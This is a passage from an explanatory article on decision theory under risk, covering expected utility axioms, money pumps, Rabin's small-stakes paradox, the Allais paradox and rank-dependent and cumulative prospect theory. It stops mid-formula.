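# Risk attitudes, bounded utility and alternatives to expected utility maximization

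## What does expected utility theory say about risk?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is uncertain of the outcomes. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then prefers the option with the highest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944 by deriving it from a few conditions on preferences. A decade later, the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to agents who must supply their own probabilities.

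People's choices often depart from expected utility theory. That alone does not trouble its defenders in philosophy, who mostly treat it as a standard for how people should choose, not a description of how they do. The harder disagreement is about whether the standard is right. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person may be more cautious, or more daring, than the theory permits. Others worry about gambles that offer enormous prizes at tiny probabilities, where maximizing expected utility seems to lead to absurd choices. Both objections depend on exactly what the theory requires, which is less than people tend to suppose.

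### Gambles and utilities

A gamble, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. For example, a coin toss might pay $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of this toss is the probability-weighted average of its payoffs, 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. An agent that ranked gambles by expected value would therefore choose the toss over a sure $40. Many people would take the $40 instead, and few of us would think they were confused.

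Expected utility theory makes room for them by averaging something other than dollars. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, a gamble with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

An outcome includes everything the agent cares about (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022), so "$40" is shorthand for the agent's whole situation with $40 added.

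To rank gambles, utilities must measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses. A toss between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above a toss between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the numbers recorded only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could be replaced with 10. The second toss would then average 5 and rank above the first.

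Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles, an idea the philosopher Frank Ramsey had come up with in 1926. We can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Then u($40) is the chance of winning $100, with nothing otherwise, that the agent considers exactly as good as a sure $40. If that chance is 52%, then u($40) = 0.52. An even toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent takes the $40.

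The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the person's preferences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, this method cannot be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two people may both answer "52%" even though one longs for the money and the other barely cares.

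### The four axioms

So far the agent has simply followed the rule of averaging utilities. Why should it? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was to start from preferences alone and put four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
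- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

They proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if its preferences maximize the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

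For a finite set of outcomes, the argument runs as follows. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome and some mixture of the best and worst outcomes. By independence, replacing every outcome in a gamble with its matching mixture doesn't change how good the gamble is for the agent. The ordinary laws of probability then reduce the gamble to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers this chance to be higher. If an outcome's utility is defined as the chance of the best outcome in its matching mixture, the overall chance is the gamble's expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4, so a computer has verified that the utility function exists and is unique.

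Utility in this sense only represents preferences between gambles. A utility of 0.52 for $40 means that the agent would give up $40 for any better than a 52% chance of $100. The agent need not calculate anything, and the utility is not its reason for taking the $40.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness may demand too much, since it is unclear that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on decision theory). Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, because many people deny that they would accept any chance of dying for $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also means risking death for $10, so Continuity seems to hold for everyday risks. Independence matters most for risk. Many people violate it in a pair of choices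 that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and most rival theories of risk weaken or drop it.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage needed a version of Independence for agents who are not given probabilities. His options are acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduces the principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

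The formal postulate behind this story concerns acts that have the same outcome if some event occurs. Suppose the choice between $40 and the coin toss takes effect only if tomorrow is dry, and if it rains the agent gets the same consolation prize whichever option it chose.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | coin toss | umbrella |
| Option 2 | sure $40 | umbrella |
| Option 3 | coin toss | new car |
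| Option 4 | sure $40 | new car |

Under Savage's postulate, an agent that prefers option 2 to option 1 must also prefer option 4 to option 3. The consolation prize is the same within each pair, so it gives no reason to favor either option. The prize also can't make the money more or less valuable, because the agent never gets both. Critics accept these claims about the outcomes but reject the conclusion, because they think that what else might have happened can affect how much a given risk should weigh.

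Savage read his postulates normatively, as a way "to police my own decisions for consistency", and compared them with the rules of logic. He admitted that he had no real refutation for someone who found their own taste more sensible than the postulates. He could only report that he felt uncomfortable when he noticed that his preferences were circular, much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and that he then had no trouble reversing one of those preferences.

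### Money pumps

A more hard-headed argument tries to show that violating the axioms costs the agent something by its own lights. A money pump is a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets one in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each time the extra prestige costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because there the pay gap is large. The dean proceeds in three steps:

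1. The candidate pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. The candidate pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. The candidate pays $20 to swap B for A.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. They would foresee that they will pay to get from B back to A, so accepting the middle swap means ending up with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they stop at C. But the dean can rearrange the offers. He first asks for $20 to settle on A at once. If the candidate refuses, he offers B, and if they refuse that too, he lets them choose between C and A. They would pick C over A at the last stage, so they would take B at the middle stage. Knowing this, they pay the $20 at the start, provided they prefer A to B by more than $20. They could have had A for free by refusing the first two offers and then choosing it.

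Gustafsson argues that money pumps support Completeness and Independence as well as Transitivity, but for Continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. A standing objection is that an agent can avoid being pumped by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, even when it would later prefer to deviate. Gustafsson rejects this objection, and the strength of the money-pump arguments against a cautious agent depends heavily on whether he is right.

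### Risk aversion as concave utility

An agent is risk-averse in some good if it prefers any sure amount of that good to a gamble with the same expected amount. Someone risk-averse in money would rather have $50 than a coin toss that pays $50 on average. An agent that always values gambles at their expected dollar amount is risk-neutral in money.

Within expected utility theory, only the utility function can account for the difference. If the agent strictly prefers $50 to the toss, then u($50) must exceed the average of u($0) and u($100), so the first $50 adds more utility than the second. A utility function that rises by less with each further unit of a good is concave, a property economists also call diminishing marginal utility. Conversely, if utility is concave, a gamble is never worth more to the agent than its expected amount for sure. Risk aversion in money is therefore equivalent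 to concave utility of money in this theory, and *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* describes this as the standard approach in economics.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most an agent would give up to avoid the risk.

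Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, in the eighteenth century. Here w has to be the agent's total wealth. If an agent owns $80, the coin toss leaves it with $80 or $180, which has the same expected utility as a certain wealth of √(80 × 180) = $120. The toss is therefore worth exactly $40 to this agent, so it is indifferent between the toss and the sure $40 in the running example. An agent with $50 values the toss at about $36.60 and takes the $40, while an agent with $1,000 values it at about $48.80 and takes the toss.

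CARA utility, short for constant absolute risk aversion, removes this dependence on wealth. Its formula is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α means more caution. Extra starting wealth only multiplies the exponential term by a common factor, which cancels from every comparison, so w can simply be the amount won. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the calculation goes as follows:

- The utility of $100 is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632, and the utility of $0 is 0.
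- The expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 0.632 ≈ 0.316.
- The certainty equivalent c solves 1 − e^(−0.01c) = 0.316, which gives c ≈ $38.

The risk premium is thus about $12, and the agent takes the sure $40, whose utility is 0.330. (Dividing 0.330 by 0.632 gives 0.52, so this is the agent that wanted a 52% chance of the $100.)

The usual measure of how sharply a utility function bends comes from John Pratt and, independently, Kenneth Arrow. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, state it as r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which marginal utility falls relative to its current level. For CARA utility, r is α at every level of wealth. For logarithmic utility, it is 1/w, which shrinks as the agent gets richer. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, shows that for small risks the risk premium is roughly half of r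 times the variance of the gamble. The coin toss has a variance of 2,500, so this approximation gives a premium of $12.50, close to the exact $12.

The two functions also differ for very large prizes. CARA utility approaches 1 as the prize grows but never reaches it. If the prize on heads rises from $100 to a billion dollars, the toss still has an expected utility below 0.5, so with α = 0.01 it is worth less than a guaranteed $70. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can make the toss worth any sum. A utility function is bounded if it stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, and unbounded otherwise. CARA utility is bounded only above, since it falls without limit as losses grow.

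Some comparisons do not depend on the shape of the utility curve. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its probability of paying at least x is no lower for any amount x, and is higher for some x. A toss that pays $110 on tails dominates our toss that pays $100 on heads, even though it does worse whenever the coin lands heads, because dominance depends only on the probability of each payoff. Every expected utility maximizer that prefers more money to less, however cautious, will prefer the dominant gamble, as long as the expected utilities are finite. Neither the sure $40 nor the $100 toss dominates the other, because the $40 is more likely to yield at least $40 and the toss is more likely to yield at least $100.

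### Is caution a separate attitude?

An expected utility maximizer can be risk-averse about money to any degree. It can also be risk-averse about welfare, if welfare can be measured independently and the agent's utility is a concave function of it. But it cannot be risk-averse about utility itself. It must be indifferent between a sure utility of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, because both have an expected utility of 0.5. If it seemed to prefer the sure option, that would only show that someone had measured its utilities wrongly.

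The main dispute over the theory is whether this is a harmless convention or a mistake about rationality. The philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the dispute in *Risk and Tradeoffs* with two people who both prefer $50 to our coin toss. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be guaranteed something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them a concave utility function, even though Alice's reason is about the outcomes and Bob's is about the gamble as a whole.

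The opposite confusion is also possible. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who refuses to exchange his only copy of a beloved book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse. The gambler objects that he has trained himself not to be risk-averse and simply has no use for a second and third copy.

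Defenders of the orthodox view can answer that utility was never meant to represent anyone's reasons, so a concave function only has to reproduce Bob's choices. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern openly left the pleasure or displeasure of gambling out of their theory. This position is consistent, but Stefánsson and Bradley object that people also use the theory to explain choices and to advise on new ones, and both uses require utilities that exist before the choice does. They concede that the complaint on Bob's behalf is empty unless someone can measure how much he values money without assuming that he maximizes expected utility. They think this is possible, and conclude that attitudes to risk are also desires, about how chances are distributed. Buchak instead treats these attitudes as a third ingredient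 of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. For her, they are judgments about how far to trade the risk of something worse for the chance of something better.

Alice and Bob make the same choice between $50 and a coin toss, so that choice alone cannot settle the matter, but a larger set of choices might. A utility function that fits Bob's caution about this toss also determines which choices would maximize his expected utility in many other gambles over the same amounts. If he reliably chooses differently, the problem can't be only that the theory misdescribes his reasons.

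## Can diminishing marginal utility explain why people refuse small bets?

Many people turn down an even chance to lose $100 or win $110, although the bet is worth $5 on average. The usual explanation is that their utility of wealth is concave, so winning $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. A theorem Matthew Rabin published in *Econometrica* in 2000 makes this explanation very hard to believe. Someone who refuses this bet at every level of wealth because their utility is concave must also refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or win $1 billion. Hardly anyone would do that, so something else must explain why people refuse the smaller bet.

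### Rabin's theorem

If an agent with wealth w refuses the bet, then

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Refusing the bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to the agent than the last $100, so each dollar of it is worth at most 10/11 as much on average. With concave utility, the marginal utility u′ is highest at the bottom of this $210 range and lowest at the top, so u′(w + 110) is at most 10/11 of u′(w − 100). If an agent refuses the bet at every wealth level, its marginal utility must therefore fall by at least 1/11 over every $210.

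A steady drop of this kind puts a ceiling on what any prize can be worth. To see how low the ceiling is, we can divide wealth into blocks of $110, going up and down from the agent's current level. The last $100 is worth no more per dollar than the whole block just below current wealth, so each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block beneath it. Let the block just below current wealth be worth 1 unit of utility. Then:

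- All the blocks above current wealth, however many there are, are worth at most 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10 units.
- A loss of $1,000 takes away nine full blocks and a little more, worth at least 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 13.6 units.

The possible loss outweighs any possible gain, so the agent refuses whatever the prize.

For example, a CARA agent with α of about 0.0009 per dollar is indifferent to the $110/$100 bet at every wealth level. It refuses any 50-50 bet that risks more than about $763, however large the prize.

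Smaller bets lead to even stranger results. Lipman and Attema (2019) calculate in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes* that if someone always refuses to risk losing $10 for a chance to gain $11, their marginal utility falls to about five billionths of its starting level as their wealth rises by $4,200.

### Does anyone refuse at every wealth level?

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with logarithmic utility, which refuses the $110/$100 bet if it owns less than $1,100 and accepts it if it owns more. The theorem requires the agent to keep refusing the bet as it gets richer, but not at every level of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, the agent refuses the bet only when it has less than $300,000. It must then also refuse an even chance to lose $2,000 or win $12 million whenever it has less than $290,000.

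In *On Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Armendt doubts that one person's preferences at one time meet even this weaker condition. Even if rich and poor people all refuse the bet, a poor person need not judge that they should refuse it if they were rich. Armendt might refuse today, but he judges that he should accept if he had an extra $100,000. He may also suspect that getting rich would make him more cautious, but that would be a change in his preferences, and the theorem concerns a single utility function.

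This point about the logic is fair, but the theorem requires far less than $100,000. Suppose an agent refuses the bet at every wealth level from $1,000 below its current wealth to $5,000 above. By the same arithmetic, it must refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or win $35,000. To avoid this kind of result, Armendt would have to start accepting the bet after becoming only a few thousand dollars richer.

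There is some evidence that many people would refuse a small, favourable bet. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and two co-authors asked 41 German students to choose between a sure sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. The sure sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and an arrangement with a casino gave the students a small chance of playing for real. At each of the six sums, a majority chose the sure sum.

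Rabin also assumes that the agent believes the stated probabilities. An agent that cares only about expected dollars will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 at every wealth level if it thinks its chance of winning is below 10/21, or about 47.6%. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, allows the agent any belief about its chances and shows that it must then refuse only those other bets that risk at least as much and offer no better ratio of gain to loss. Someone who refuses to risk $100 to win $110 must also refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1,100, but may accept the same risk to win $1 million. Whitmeyer's proof limits what we can infer from refusals alone. When the bet is on an ordinary coin, though, it defends expected utility against Rabin's argument only if the agent acts as if the coin were biased against it.

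### Gains and losses instead of wealth

Rabin's derivation treats $110 as a prize in one bet and as part of the agent's starting wealth in another. This makes sense only if utility depends on final wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2006) reply that the theorem is a problem for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income, in which the outcomes are the amounts won and lost. An agent who refuses the same small bet at many wealth levels then reveals only how they value small gains and losses, so we can't infer anything about large ones from those refusals.

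Rabin's own explanation was loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from the status quo more heavily than equal gains. If losses count double, risking $100 for $110 is a bad bet, but risking $1,000 for $3,000 is a good one. If this penalty on losses is the same at all stakes, it also rules out risking $100,000 for $110,000. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) proposes a penalty that shrinks as the stakes grow, so that an agent can refuse the small bet and accept scaled-up versions of it.

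Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate loss aversion from other explanations in an experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam. 88% of the students refused an even chance to win €11 or lose €10. Their measured utility for moderate gains was close to a straight line, so curved utility was not the reason they refused.

The students may also have given the better outcome less weight than its probability. A weight below 10/21 on winning would be enough to make them refuse, just as a belief below 10/21 was enough for Whitmeyer's agent. The researchers therefore measured the probability to which each student gave a weight of exactly one half, which averaged 63%. They then offered the bet again with each student's own figure as the chance of winning, and 74% still refused. This correction assumes that people weight the probabilities of gains and losses in the same way. When the researchers dropped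 that assumption, the chance of winning at which the two weights were equal averaged 52%, and 87% refused the bet when their own figure was used.

The most direct test described the same final amounts in two ways, again using each student's balancing probability:

| Extra payment | Risky option | Safe option | Chose the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €11 | win €11 or lose €10 | nothing | 78% |
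| €1 | win €21 or nothing | €10 | 62% |

In both rows, the student ends up with €22 or €1 from the risky option and €11 from the safe one. If only final wealth mattered, the choices in the two rows should match. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that the reference point explains Rabin's paradox and that curved utility and probability weighting contribute nothing. That conclusion seems somewhat too strong given a gap of 16 percentage points among 77 people, especially as most of them still chose the safe option when neither option involved a loss. The researchers had expected some of this remaining caution, because people tend to underweight the probability of a gain.

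None of these choices shows the same person accepting a large bet. Lipman and Attema tested both halves of the paradox on 201 business students, using imaginary health outcomes such as hours of life or lives saved in an epidemic. Each pair had a small bet, with an even chance to gain 11 or lose 10, and a large bet, with an even chance to gain 10,000 or lose 100. Depending on the scenario, between 43% and 64% of students refused the small bet and accepted the large one. Many others accepted both, and around 14% refused both, as the theorem would require. Lipman and Attema suspect that some of those who refused both didn't want extra life in poor health, or disliked gambling with lives at all.

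### Other theories have the same problem

Replacing expected utility with a different rule for combining probabilities and utilities may not solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to a broad range of rival theories. Their result covers risk-averse preferences that meet a smoothness condition. If an agent with such preferences refuses a small favorable bet whatever other risks it faces, it must also refuse some extremely attractive large bets.

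Cox and Sadiraj likewise argue that if the problem is general, it affects every theory with a concave function of money gains, including those with loss aversion. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, construct a parallel paradox for theories that explain caution by weighting probabilities instead of by concave utility.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove the most general result in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They assume almost nothing about the agent except that it prefers a stochastically dominant gamble. When a person is offered a small bet, the rest of their wealth is uncertain too. With enough of this background risk, accepting a favorable bet stochastically dominates refusing it.

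How much background risk is enough depends on the bet's riskiness, defined as 1/α, where α is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion of a CARA agent who is indifferent to the bet. The $110/$100 bet has a riskiness of about $1,100, so the standard deviation of background wealth has to be at least $1,557 or $1,997, depending on which of two common bell-shaped distributions wealth follows. For an $11/$10 bet, a standard deviation of $200 is enough under either distribution. By comparison, someone with $100,000 in an index fund faces a standard deviation of around $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

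Even so, in a survey by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler, 71% of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, refused a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. If they had considered the bet together with their investments, refusing it would have meant, for many, choosing a lower chance of reaching any given level of wealth. Mu and colleagues think it more likely that people evaluate a bet separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing.

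Their theorem requires either a fairly thick lower tail in the distribution of wealth or a floor below which wealth cannot fall. With a floor at zero and normally distributed wealth averaging $100,000, the threshold for the $110/$100 bet rises to about $10,500, which is a lot for a cautious saver but not for most of the bank's clients.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, combined experimental choices in Paraguay with survey data on income and also found evidence of narrow framing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that people frame bets narrowly because the outcomes of the bet at hand come to mind more easily than background wealth.

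### Caution as misperception

The explanations so far have all assumed that people who refuse small bets are acting on a preference. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that they may instead be trying to maximize expected wealth but perceiving the numbers imprecisely. When people judge at a glance which of two clouds has more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers, not the difference. This fits a model in which the brain records a number n as log n plus a random error whose typical size is the same for large and small numbers.

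Someone whose impressions of amounts are noisy does best on average by discounting the extreme impressions, which makes ratios between amounts seem closer to one than they are. Suppose a person choosing between a sure $50 and an even chance of $110 shrinks the logarithm of the ratio between the two amounts by a fifth. The prize is 2.2 times the sure amount but seems only about 1.9 times as large. An even chance is worth taking only if the prize is at least double the sure amount, so the person takes the $50. The same person would take a sure $5 over an even chance of $11, because the ratio is the same. An agent with a smooth utility function, by contrast, is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small enough.

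This account also explains why people choose differently when they face the same bet twice. Khaw and colleagues found that people whose choices were more random were also more cautious about small stakes. Other researchers replicated this and linked both traits to a separate measure of how imprecisely a person represents numbers, and another experiment found that people became more cautious when they had less attention to spare. These findings would be surprising if caution were simply a matter of taste. In a follow-up paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford found that the size of the stakes affects how cautious people are, and even whether they avoid or seek risk. But the theory concerns intuitive judgments, so it explains less well why someone would work out the expected value on paper and still refuse the bet.

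### Is it irrational to refuse?

Rabin's theorem makes it very unlikely that people refuse small bets because of diminishing marginal utility of wealth, but it leaves open whether they should refuse them. A defender of expected utility can accept all the evidence and still say that a person with ordinary savings should take the $110/$100 bet.

The leading explanations make this defense fairly attractive. If people refuse because of noisy perception, they are making a mistake by their own standards. If they refuse because of how the outcomes are described, most decision theorists would call that irrational, as Bleichrodt and colleagues note. Armendt agrees that it is irrational to reverse a choice merely because of a new description, but thinks a rational agent might still care about the difference between gaining and losing, since where a strategy starts may be relevant to how good it is.

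The theorem also supports Buchak's view that attitudes to risk are a separate ingredient of rational choice less than it seems to. She uses it to argue that concave utility cannot account for ordinary caution. But her theory respects stochastic dominance, so the result of Mu and colleagues also applies to it. An agent that follows her rule and takes enough background risk into account must accept the small bet, just as an expected utility maximizer with the same background risk would. Her case must therefore rest on other choices, such as the pair Allais devised.

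## How do rank-dependent theories and prospect theory weigh probabilities?

In 1953, Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles over very large sums. In the dollar version that experimenters often use, the first choice is between:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
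- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to put a certain million at risk, but if they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly lower chance of a much bigger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0).

Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

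Preferring D to C means that 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($0) leaves

0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M),

which contradicts the previous line. We can also think of the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

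The two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100, and the two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets. Choosing A and D therefore violates the sure-thing principle.

Allais devised a second example, now known as the common-ratio effect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's version, people tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the sure $3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000.

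Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant his example as an argument about what is rational, and that decision theorists did not treat it mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility theory until the late 1970s. Experiments can test whether people's choices violate the theory, but not whether those choices are rational.

### How common is the pattern?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "fragile". In 38 of the experiments, people who chose A and D clearly outnumbered those who chose B and C. Another 27 showed no systematic difference, and 16 showed the reverse pattern.

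How often people show the standard pattern, choosing A and D, depends on how the experimenter sets up the choices. When Conlisk offered 236 people the classic gambles with imaginary millions, 44% chose A and D and 7% chose B and C. When he broke the same gambles into three steps for another 212 people, the figures were 11% and 17%. Huck and Müller used real prizes of up to about $28 in a laboratory, and only 8% of their subjects violated expected utility theory in either direction. The pattern can also reverse when the probabilities change. In the classic gambles, going from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and adds ten to the top prize and one to the chance of winning nothing. When Baillon and colleagues divided the points almost evenly between the top prize and nothing, 56% of subjects chose B and C and only 3% chose A and D. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the standard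 pattern more often when the middle prize was close to the top one.

Experience with money does not seem to stop people from violating Independence. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with prizes of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Fifty-three percent of them made the choices that violate Independence.

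The common-ratio effect appears more robust. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found it in 59% of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 10%, though some of this could be due to random errors. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors of the same size will reverse the second choice more often than the first. More people may then choose the sure $3,000 than the 25% chance of it, even if everyone is trying to maximize expected utility.

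McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for the amounts that would make them indifferent. They found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too, and propose a stricter test on choices. In the usual models, random errors can shrink a majority but can't turn it into a minority. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore count the effect only when the majority prefers the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. Of the 143 designs, 41% pass this test and 7% pass the equivalent test for the reverse effect. The effect therefore seems real for the kinds of gambles that experimenters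 have usually chosen, but far from universal.

### Weighting the chance of doing at least so well

One explanation for choosing A and D is that a rise from 99% to 100% feels larger than a rise from 10% to 11%. Kahneman and Tversky built this into their 1979 prospect theory. They replaced each outcome's probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is higher than p for small probabilities and lower for moderate and large ones.

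However, weighting each probability separately can make an agent prefer a gamble that is plainly worse. Suppose w(10%) = 0.186 and w(5%) = 0.132, and that value is proportional to money. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth about $19. If we reduce the prize to $99 in half of the winning cases, the agent has a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Each chance gets a weight of 0.132, so the new gamble is worth about $26, although the original stochastically dominates it.

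Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before they evaluate the rest. According to Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, most economists found this unsatisfactory. John Quiggin had proposed a neater solution in 1982, which was to apply the weighting function to the probability of doing at least so well instead of the probability of each outcome. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the rank-dependent utility of a gamble is

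RDU = u(x₁) + w(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, and then adds each improvement multiplied by the weighted chance of getting at least that far. If w(p) = p, this is just expected utility.

For example, take a gamble with a 20% chance of nothing, a 30% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Let u(x) = x and w(p) = p², so that only the weighting can make the agent cautious. The chance of at least $50 is 0.8 and the chance of $100 is 0.5, so

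RDU = 0 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 32 + 12.5 = 44.5.

The agent values the gamble at $44.50, although its expected value is $65. Rearranging the sum gives a decision weight for each outcome:

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $50 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 |
| $0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |

The weights always add up to one, and they depend on rank. If the $100 prize shrank to $20, the $50 prize would become the best outcome and its weight would fall from 0.39 to 0.3² = 0.09, even though its probability would still be 0.3.

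Quiggin's rule respects stochastic dominance because a dominant gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching every outcome level, and a higher chance never gets a lower weight. Splitting a 10% chance into two 5% chances no longer increases its total weight, which is still w(10%).

The rule can also accommodate Allais's choices. With w(p) = p², lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.020, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only 0.11² − 0.10² ≈ 0.002. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the agent chooses A and D whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

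### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's idea in 1992 and called the result cumulative prospect theory. Unlike plain rank-dependent utility, it defines outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point, often the status quo. Gains and losses have separate weighting functions. For a gain, the function applies to the chance of gaining at least that much, and for a loss, to the chance of losing at least that much. A gamble's overall value is the sum of the weighted values of its gains and losses.

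Tversky and Kahneman proposed the value function

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

and the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

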